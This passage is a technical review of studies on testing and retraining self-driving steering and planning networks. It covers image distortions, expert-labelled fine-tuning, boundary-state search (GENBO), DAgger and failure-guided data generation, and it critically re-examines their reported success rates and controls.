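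The offline limit may have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° as the error that would take a car a metre off-centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5° to the road, but by the formula above, a car whose front wheels stay turned by 2.5° would be about 4 metres off in that time. A stricter limit would have turned some of the 150 surprises into offline failures. But the limit can't fully explain the disagreement between offline and online results, because the rank correlation between prediction error and distance from the lane centre, which doesn't depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), had found disagreement in 44% of 50 scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, with the offline test giving the better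 result every time.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which an engineer could rely on the offline result and skip the closed-loop test. They found none that predicted agreement between the two more than 71% of the time. For Autumn, a curved road predicted disagreement 95% of the time.

These networks were trained on real images but drove in a simulator, which may be one reason they failed so often. The study also compares each network's results across scenarios, not before and after retraining. Still, it suggests that retraining may well keep some cars on the road if it removes very large offline errors. A fall in offline error from 0.10 to 0.09, like the one Tian and colleagues measured on unaltered images, is almost no evidence of better driving.

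Newer systems show the same gap. Gao and colleagues tested four planners on turns from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans made from recorded positions, and 86% to 95% of the plans succeeded. When the same planners drove by themselves in three simulators, they completed 9% to 68% of the turns, even though the rule for success was looser.

The ranking of distortions changed on a real street too. Lambertenghi and colleagues distorted the live camera images in a Volkswagen Passat and compared the results with an offline test of the same distortions. Offline error and the rate of failure on the road had a rank correlation of 0.56, but none of the five worst combinations of distortion and strength offline was among the five worst on the road. For example, artificial raindrops changed the predictions considerably (MSE 0.80), but the car still finished the route with the strongest version. Glass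 blur had an MSE of only 0.23 but made the car oversteer at three of its five strengths.

### From 38 distortions to 32

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, had earlier studied distortions in simulators. They searched the research literature for ways to distort an image and kept reading until ten papers in a row added nothing new. This gave them 38 kinds, including noise, blur, fog, false colours and black rectangles. They then removed six:

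- Shearing, rotation and reflection can change the picture so much that even a person could not choose a sensible steering command.
- CycleGAN works only on images like those it trained on, and style transfer, which repaints an image in the style of another, adds unrealistic textures and colours.
- Zoom blur took 95.6 milliseconds per image. At 30 images a second, the simulator leaves only 33.3 milliseconds for each one, so a slow distortion could cause a crash that has nothing to do with what the image looks like.

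Each of the remaining 32 distortions comes in five strengths. The team raised the strength until they could no longer make out the scene, took the last setting at which they still could as the maximum, and divided the range below it into five equal steps. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), which describes the software that grew out of this work, adds that three people made these judgements independently.

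The extent to which a distortion impairs driving depends heavily on the simulator. In Udacity's simulator, a Dave-2 network that had completed all ten test roads on clear images completed only 30% of its runs with artificial snow and 24% with false colours. In the Donkey Car simulator, which models a small radio-controlled car, a Dave-2 network completed 96% of its runs with artificial snow and 82% with false colours. The fine-tuning experiment used only Udacity's simulator because Donkey Car doesn't simulate weather.

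### Correct commands from an expert controller

For the fine-tuning experiment, Dave-2 predicted the throttle as well as the steering angle. The labels came from an expert controller, an ordinary program that uses the car's exact position in the simulator. It steers towards points along the planned path and slows the car down when it strays from the lane centre. The experiment had six steps:

1. The expert drove a set of randomly generated roads in clear weather.
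2. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained Dave-2 on recordings of these drives.
3. They generated two new roads and let the trained network drive them while their software distorted the camera images, using every kind of distortion at all five strengths.
4. Meanwhile the expert ran in "shadow mode". It calculated the command it would have given at each moment, but did not control the car.
5. They fine-tuned the network for one epoch on the distorted images, with the expert's commands as labels.
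6. They drove both the original and the fine-tuned network on separate test roads, in clear weather and in seven kinds of simulated weather and lighting.

This solves much of DeepTest's labelling problem. The expert doesn't use the camera, so its command is right for the car's true position no matter how the image looks.

The labels also cover positions that careful driving never produces. If fog on the image makes the network drift half a metre to the right, the expert's command is to steer left. Examples like this could improve driving in any weather. Gao and colleagues' lane-keeping network benefited from similar examples, and other researchers have deliberately collected examples from difficult vehicle positions without distorting any images.

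The software applied every distortion at every strength while the network was driving, and nobody selected the images on which it failed. This makes the procedure closer to ordinary data augmentation than to retraining on failures. If each run ended when the car left the road, the distortions the network handled worst would have contributed the fewest images. The newer software can search for combinations of road and distortion that make a car fail, but Leonhard and colleagues do not report retraining a network on what it finds.

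### Success rates before and after fine-tuning

A run counts as a success if the car reaches the end of the road within 200 seconds without leaving its lane. "Moonshine" and "starry" are night-time settings. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of roads, assuming 14 roads per condition.

| Weather | Before | After | Roads completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% | 9 → 11 |
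| Fog | 14% | 57% | 2 → 8 |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 6 → 11 |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 5 → 11 |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% | 8 → 9 |
| Moonshine | 21% | 78% | 3 → 11 |
| Starry | 21% | 78% | 3 → 11 |
| Dark/overcast | 5% (probably 50%) | 85% | 7 → 12 |

Lambertenghi and colleagues write that they used 15 test roads, but their numbers fit 14. In clear weather, for instance, the original network failed five times, and the printed success rate is 64%, which is correct for 14 roads. For 15, it would be 67%. Every other row also fits 14, except the one for the original network in dark, overcast conditions, which lists seven failures and a success rate of 5%. Seven failures in 14 runs would give 50%, and no whole number of successes out of 14 or 15 gives 5%, so the printed rate is most likely missing a zero.

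The study's largest reported gain, 80 percentage points, depends on the 5% figure. With the corrected figure, the gain in dark, overcast conditions is about 36 points, and the largest gains are 57 points, in the two night-time settings. The full logs published with the code should show which figure is right.

Even with this correction, the improvement is large. Over the seven conditions other than clear weather, the original network completed 34 of 98 runs and the fine-tuned one completed 73. But each condition had only 14 runs per network, so the gains of two roads in clear weather and one at dawn could easily be chance. The study also compares only one original network with one fine-tuned network, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary with repeated training.

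After fine-tuning, the network failed on three roads in each of five conditions, including clear weather, out of the eight tested. These may have been the same three roads each time, in which case the shape of the road, rather than the weather, had become the main difficulty in those conditions. Fog remained hard, with six failures.

### How new the weather was

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on distortions improves driving in unseen weather. The weather was unseen in the sense that the network had never driven in the simulator's own weather. The distortions are filters applied to a finished image, while the simulator creates rain, snow and fog with moving particles, and creates darkness by changing the sky and the light. The gains therefore carried over from one source of images to another, which most of the offline experiments did not test.

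But the network had already trained on imitations of much of this weather, since the 32 distortions include fog, snow, frosted glass, and changes in brightness and contrast. None of them imitates rain, so rain is the best test of whether the benefit extends to new kinds of weather. The network completed five more roads in rain, almost as many as the gains of six in fog and six in snow.

In a second experiment in the same study, Lambertenghi and colleagues fine-tuned SegFormer, a network that labels each pixel of an image as road, vehicle, building and so on, on distorted images from a simulated drive. They tested it on a different drive and measured overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. Fine-tuning raised the overlap from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain, from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog, and from 0.663 to 0.718 in clear weather. The gain was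 largest in rain, which again had no counterpart among the distortions, so the benefit probably isn't limited to the effects that the filters imitate.

A stricter test would be to fine-tune on all the filters except fog, snow, brightness and contrast, then measure how much of the improvement in simulated fog, snow and darkness remains.

### New roads, expert labels and no control

Besides distorted images, the fine-tuned network received images from two new roads, an extra epoch of training, and the expert's commands for positions it had reached by its own driving. Any of these could have helped, and Lambertenghi and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison network on undistorted images from the same two roads.

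The results in clear weather suggest that the other ingredients may have mattered. Even without fog or darkness, the fine-tuned network completed two more roads than the original, which failed on five. Five of the test roads differed drastically from the original training roads. These may well have been the five that the original network failed on, in which case extra practice on unfamiliar roads could explain the gain.

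By a rough calculation, a little over a third of the network's gain outside clear weather might have nothing to do with distortion. The network completed 39 more runs across the seven other conditions, or 5.6 per condition. If new roads and expert labels added two completed runs in each condition, as they may have in clear weather, they would account for 14 of the 39.

Learning to return to the lane centre could also help more in bad weather than in good. If fog causes one bad prediction that moves the car half a metre off-centre, the original network might continue off the road, because it learned only from the expert's own drives, which may have included few such positions. A network that has learned to return to the centre can recover, even if fog still misleads it just as often. In the table, this would look like robustness to fog, even though the network had learned nothing about fog.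 Repeating the same fine-tuning with the distortion filters switched off would be enough to produce a comparison network and show how often this happens.

Gao and colleagues' results show why fine-tuning experiments need a control. They fine-tuned their lane-keeping network on examples of recovery from pushes, while shifting the navigation route it received so that it would rely less on the route and more on the camera. Two such versions completed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns in the Odyssey simulator than the networks they started from. However, a control network trained for as many steps with no new data gained 5 points, and no fine-tuned network was clearly better than this control.

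The later street tests with the Passat avoid two of these problems. Lambertenghi and colleagues added only distorted copies of the original training images, so the fine-tuned network got no new roads or expert labels. This doubled its training data, and they did not give the original network an equally large undistorted set. But the original network had trained until its error on held-out images stopped improving, so more training on the same images would probably not have helped it much. The fine-tuned network's clear lead in bad conditions is therefore better evidence than the simulator study that the distorted images themselves help.

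### Less steady driving in clear weather

The fine-tuned network completed more roads in the simulator but often drove them less smoothly. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured this as jitter, the rate at which the car's distance from the lane centre changes, as a percentage of the lane's width. A car that holds a steady line has low jitter even if that line is off-centre. The table gives the average jitter over successful runs and the average time to complete a road.

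| Weather | Jitter | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.32% → 5.20% | 28.3 → 34.9 |
| Fog | 4.18% → 3.93% | 24.5 → 26.6 |
| Rain | 3.08% → 3.35% | 57.1 → 26.6 |
| Snow | 3.08% → 4.39% | 48.9 → 27.1 |
| Dawn | 2.56% → 4.47% | 73.2 → 24.7 |
| Moonshine | 2.68% → 3.98% | 98.4 → 24.7 |
| Starry | 2.78% → 3.29% | 98.2 → 26.9 |
| Dark/overcast | 2.66% → 3.33% | 37.3 → 24.4 |

Jitter rose in seven of the eight conditions, but most of these increases have a possible harmless explanation. Failed runs don't count towards the average, so the fine-tuned network's average includes roads that the original network could not finish, and these were probably harder. In snow, for example, the average covers eleven roads instead of five. If jitter on the original five stayed at 3.08%, an average of 5.5% on the six additional roads would explain the whole increase.

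Speed may also have contributed. In the two night-time settings, the original network took almost 100 seconds over the few roads it completed, while the fine-tuned one averaged about 25. A faster car moves sideways more quickly for the same steering error, but it may weave less over a whole road.

Neither explanation works in clear weather, where jitter more than doubled. The fine-tuned network took longer on average there and completed only two more roads than before. If it drove the other nine as smoothly as the original had, jitter on those two would have to average 18%, about eight times the original level. The increase is therefore probably a real loss of smoothness, in the conditions where most driving takes place. Only the success rate supports the claim by Lambertenghi and colleagues that the network retained its original abilities in clear weather.

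One possible cause is that they fine-tuned the network on the new, distorted images alone, which is also how Hu and colleagues' image classifiers lost accuracy on ordinary images. A steering network that has lost some of its ability to drive in clear weather might still reach the end of the road but weave on the way. The expert's commands could also have contributed, because many are corrections, and a network that learns to correct too strongly will swing from side to side.

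The street tests fit the first explanation. For these tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues kept all the original images in the training data, and the fine-tuned network steered more smoothly in clear weather than the original network. They measured jitter differently, as the average change from one steering command to the next, and it fell from 0.64 to 0.44. The car also stayed closer to its reference path, averaging a distance of 1.02 instead of 1.18. Jitter also fell on the wet road, in sun glare and with raindrops on the windscreen. It rose only with mud on the windscreen, from 0.27 to 0.38, although the original network never finished the route in that condition.

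## Retraining on driving situations at the edge of failure

A test generator can also change where the car starts instead of altering the camera image. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) puts a simulated car into awkward positions, finds those from which Dave-2 cannot recover, and retrains the network on an expert's recoveries. The retrained networks completed more runs on new tracks, but the experiment doesn't show that the search for failures caused the improvement.

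### Recoveries driven by an autopilot

The program GENBO searches for pairs of nearly identical starting states (the car's position, heading and speed), where the network recovers from one state but not the other. It begins with a pair from which the network can keep the car in its lane for 12.5 seconds. It then makes the pair harder in several steps, by moving the car away from the lane centre, turning it away from the direction of the road or raising its speed. A binary search through the resulting sequence finds where the network starts to fail. The two states in a pair differ by at most 40 cm, 7.2 degrees and 3 km/h. In one pair, the car has the same position and heading in both states, and the network keeps it in its lane at about 24 km/h but not at 27 km/h.

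For the retraining, Biagiola and Tonella used an autopilot, a conventional controller that has access to the car's exact position on the track. They placed it in the failing state of each pair and let it drive for 100 steps, or five seconds. They labeled the camera images from each drive with the autopilot's steering commands. If the autopilot also left the lane, they discarded the attempt. They then trained Dave-2 from scratch on the original and new images combined.

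The original data were about 5,000 images from three laps of one track. The autopilot followed the middle of the lane, so the images included very few recoveries. Each recovery adds at most 100 images, so a search that finds six pairs enlarges the data by at most about 12%.

### DAgger, the older way to collect expert labels

Collecting an expert's commands in difficult states is an older idea. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

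1. The expert drives, and the network learns from the recording.
2. The network drives, and the expert supplies the correct command for each state it reaches.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the network trains again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps the version that does best in validation.

Step 2 is there because errors build up when a network drives by itself. Suppose a network trained only on the expert's driving gives the wrong command with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. In a run of T steps, one mistake can lead to others until the end, so the guarantee on its performance is weak:

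$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here J is the total cost of a run, at most 1 per step, π is the network and π* is the expert. If ε is instead the error rate in states the network itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most one wrong command can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. Over 100 steps with ε at 0.001, the first limit is 10. If the expert can undo any mistake within three steps, u is at most about 3 and the second limit is 0.3.

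Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A linear model steered from images of 25 by 19 pixels, and a person supplied the correct commands. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The source of the examples mattered as well as their number. A comparison model that learned from the expert's own driving did not improve with more laps, because those laps were all much alike.

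GENBO resembles a single round of DAgger but chooses states differently. In DAgger, the expert labels states that the network reached by its own driving. GENBO instead places the car directly in a state. Because it limits position, heading and speed separately, it can produce combinations that the network may never reach, such as full speed in the middle of a bend, where the car would normally have slowed down. The autopilot also drives from the first step, so the images show its recovery rather than the positions that the network's mistakes would lead to. The simulator study by Lambertenghi and colleagues is closer to DAgger, since their network drove while the expert only calculated commands.

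### Success on eight new tracks

Biagiola and Tonella tested retraining on two copies of Dave-2 saved at different points in the same training run. The final copy had the lowest validation error, and the earlier copy was slightly less well trained. They ran each search nine times and trained a new network on the results of each run that found at least one pair.

For comparison, they also collected pairs with a simpler evolutionary search. It makes the same kinds of change to a pair but omits the binary search and keeps whichever version takes the car further from the lane centre.

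The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car kept to its lane for 30 seconds, about one lap at top speed. Track 2 is the mirror image of the training track. The other seven are random variations of it, with more turns and in most cases sharper ones.

| Track | Earlier copy | After GENBO | After simpler search | Final copy | After GENBO | After simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
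| 2 | 16 | 75 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 41.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 72 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.57 |
| 5 | 21 | 86.56 | 70.60 | 70 | 93 | 57.29 |
| 6 | 0 | 19.67 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 5.29 |
| 7 | 33 | 80.67 | 55.60 | 23 | 78 | 40.43 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8.75 | 32.76 | 22.78 | 18.75 | 32.50 | 19.52 |

With GENBO's states, average success rose from 8.75% to 32.76% for the earlier copy and from 18.75% to 32.50% for the final one. Every network still completed all its runs on the training track. The gains on tracks 5 and 7 were large, but for both copies, success stayed at 1% or below on four of the eight tracks.

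Biagiola and Tonella report that both gains are statistically significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size. If they compared the eight track averages, the significance is borderline. Only five tracks changed in each case, and even when all five improve, the exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.06. The simpler search changed only three tracks for the earlier copy, too few to reach significance on this test however large the changes are, so its nonsignificant result is little evidence that it doesn't help.

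### What the earlier copy should be compared with

The larger gain, from 8.75% to 32.76%, is partly an effect of longer training. Biagiola and Tonella stopped training the earlier copy before it had finished, but they trained its replacements from scratch until the replacements stopped improving. The final copy is a fairer baseline because it was fully trained on the same original data. Against that baseline, the gain is 14 points instead of 24, almost the same as the final copy's own gain.

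This baseline also shows a regression on track 3, where the final copy succeeded in 56% of runs and the networks retrained on GENBO's states for the earlier copy never succeeded. The loss doesn't appear in the paper's comparison because the earlier copy never succeeded there either.

Success rates differed widely between the two original copies, even without new data. A few more epochs of training raised the success rate from 0% to 56% on track 3 and from 21% to 70% on track 5, but lowered it from 16% to zero on track 2. On average, the extra epochs raised it by 10 percentage points. A change on one track is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the added images.

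### One recovery per network

With the simpler search, the final copy's average success rose only from 18.75% to 19.52%, and success fell from 56% to 0.14% on track 3 and from 70% to 57% on track 5. This does not necessarily mean that the simpler search finds worse training examples.

But it also found far fewer pairs, 0.78 per run (seven over nine runs) against GENBO's 5.89. The printed success rates are all multiples of one seventh (41.43 is 290/7, for instance), as one would expect from an average over seven networks with 100 runs each. If they are such averages, each of the seven networks learned from exactly one recovery, or at most 100 new images among 5,000. GENBO's networks had about 590 new images on average, minus any from recoveries that the autopilot failed to complete.

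The network probably failed on track 3 because training from scratch on slightly different data produced a different network, not because of the one recovery. All the networks that Biagiola and Tonella retrained for the earlier copy also scored zero on that track, whichever search had supplied the states. The simpler search produced gains on tracks 2 and 4, where GENBO produced none.

GENBO's results for the final copy should be averages over nine networks, yet all of them are whole numbers, which would very rarely happen by chance. They may be medians or rounded figures, or they may come from a single network, in which case the 72% on track 3 could be luck.

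The experiment does show that GENBO finds more pairs within a fixed number of simulations, which is useful to a tester. Biagiola and Tonella could have compared the value of the pairs themselves by retraining each network on the same number of recoveries, whichever search they came from.

### Recoveries from random states

The experiment did not include a network trained on an equal number of recoveries from random states. A program could generate these without testing Dave-2, by choosing a position, heading and speed at random within GENBO's limits and letting the autopilot drive for 100 steps. Training on them might well work, because the original laps contain so few recoveries that almost any would be new to the network. The Dave-2 team used shifted and rotated camera views to teach recovery, without searching for failures.

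An experimenter could also use GENBO's pairs to train one network on the failing states and another on their partners, from which Dave-2 already recovers. The two states in a pair are so close together that the autopilot's recoveries from them should be much the same. If both networks improved equally, the benefit would come from starting well away from the normal line, whether or not Dave-2 fails there.

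Ordinary data augmentation might be enough for track 2, since mirroring the training images and reversing their steering angles would give the network practice at nearly the same bends. The final copy never completed a run on that track, before or after retraining with GENBO.

### DeepAtash and its extension to lane keeping

DeepAtash searches for the kind of failure a developer specifies. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023) first tried it on one classifier of handwritten digits and one of film reviews. The developer picks two features, such as the numbers of positive and negative words in a review, and a range for each. The program then alters existing inputs until their features fall within or near those ranges and the classifier gets them wrong.

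They fine-tuned each classifier on its original data plus half of the failures, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on those held-out failures rose from zero to between 97% and 99.9%. Accuracy on the ordinary test data also rose slightly, from 99.11% to about 99.2% for digits and from 88.19% to about 89.6% for reviews.

A year later, *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) extended the method to lane keeping. The generated inputs are roads, and the features include the sharpness of the tightest bend, the number of turns and the car's average position in the lane. Simulating each road is slow, and the original DeepAtash found no suitable failures in ten hours. The new version, DeepAtash-LR, uses linear regression to predict how the car will behave and simulates only the promising roads.

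The network was a version of Dave-2 that had learned from the BeamNG simulator's autopilot on 40 random roads. Zohdinasab and colleagues fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on the original data and 80% of the failures. They then tested it on the remaining 20% of the failures and on ten ordinary random roads.

| Features of the generated roads | Success on held-out failures | Success on ordinary roads | MSE on ordinary roads |
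|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpest bend and position in lane | 0% → 75% | 100% → 99% | 0.0006 → 0.0003 |
| Sharpest bend and number of turns | 0% → 57% | 100% → 93% | 0.0006 → 0.0003 |
| Number of turns and steering variation | 0% → 58% | 100% → 100% | 0.0006 → 0.0003 |

The fine-tuned networks completed more than half of the roads on which the original had failed. Part of this gain may come from how the roads were chosen. The original network scored zero on them by definition, so any change in its driving could only raise the score. Another network trained on the same 40 roads might also have passed some of them. Zohdinasab and colleagues did not fine-tune a network for equally long on the original data plus new random roads, which would have shown how much the failures themselves contributed.

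Prediction error on the ordinary roads halved in all three cases, but the car did not drive better on those roads in any of them. In one case, success fell from 100% to 93%, an average drop of 0.7 roads out of ten per fine-tuned network, which was not statistically significant. An engineer who measured only prediction error would have expected the driving to improve.

### Closed-loop retraining in 2026

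States at the edge of failure also exist in much larger driving networks. Gao and colleagues started each turn from eight slightly different states in the HUGSIM simulator. For most of the networks they tested, between 23% and 41% of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. They also rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction. When they rotated it in the direction to which each network was more sensitive, three networks failed 18% to 32% of the turns they had otherwise completed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs.

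They then used DAgger to improve the lane-keeping network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In the AlpaSim simulator, the original network completed 19% of turns. Training on recordings of human driving raised this to 51%, and adding DAgger raised it to 76%. The full training also raised the completion rate from 11% to 56% in the Odyssey simulator and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM, though the network had trained in neither. Part of this gain, as described earlier, came from examples of the network's own driving.

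Further training on artificial pushes, the part of their work closest to GENBO, fixed the failures caused by the pushes but did not help with undisturbed turns. In HUGSIM, the fine-tuned network's turn completion rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of a control trained for equally long without the new data (95% interval: 6 to 27 points).

The network seems to have learned to recover by following the navigation route in its input. That worked in AlpaSim, but Odyssey's route can lie metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the network had driven cleanly before fine-tuning, it managed only two afterwards. When Gao and colleagues supplied an accurate route, it managed 11.

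Dave-2 receives no route, so it could not have made this mistake. But all of GENBO's recoveries came from one track, and Dave-2 could have learned to rely on something specific to that track. Its gains on tracks 5 and 7 suggest that it also learned something more general. One reason Dave-2 benefited and openpilot's network did not may be that Dave-2's original data had few recoveries, while openpilot's network had already learned from its own mistakes through DAgger.

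The best available comparison between failures and random examples with expert labels comes from Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. The driving task was to avoid a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle, in digital reconstructions of real streets. A rule-based expert demonstrated how to drive each scene correctly. The researchers sorted the scenes into four groups by the time left before a collision, and after each round of training they generated more scenes for the groups with the most failures. With failure rates of 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for example, half of the new scenes would go to the first group.

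They tested this on ReCogDrive, a network that plans the car's path. The table shows how often its plans avoided the pedestrian. All four versions in the lower rows started from the network that came out of the first round and trained for the same number of steps.

| Training | Plans without a collision |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 39.0% |
| After the first round | 66.7% |
| More scenes, chosen at random | about 69% |
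| More scenes, spread evenly over the groups | 69.1% |
| More scenes, guided by the first round's failures | 72.3% |
| More scenes, guided by each round's failures | 75.1% |

Using failures to guide generation added about 6 points over random or even selection, and updating the guidance after each round accounted for nearly half of that. Most of the total improvement came in the first round, before there was any guidance. The test used 200 scenes from only 20 places, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Luo and colleagues also used failures only to decide how many scenes of each kind to generate, and did not search for individual failures as GENBO does.

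They also found that training on dangerous scenes alone can make a network overcautious. When they left out matching scenes without a pedestrian, collision-free plans rose to 94.4%, which would rank this version first if only collisions counted. But the network also braked when nobody was there, and its progress score in those scenes fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

The comparison between guided and random selection used plans made from fixed positions, and such gains can disappear when the network drives by itself. Retraining another network, AutoVLA, raised its share of collision-free plans from 26% to 58%, but when it drove by itself, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of scenes, up from 36% before retraining. Two further rounds of training in closed loop cut this to 12%. ReCogDrive's collision rate fell at both stages, from 44% to 10% and then to 5%.

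Luo and colleagues also put ReCogDrive in a real car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. The original network passed safely in one of five trials, the version retrained on fixed positions in four, and the version with further closed-loop training in two. The version that did best in the simulator was therefore not the best on the track, though five trials are too few to rank the versions.
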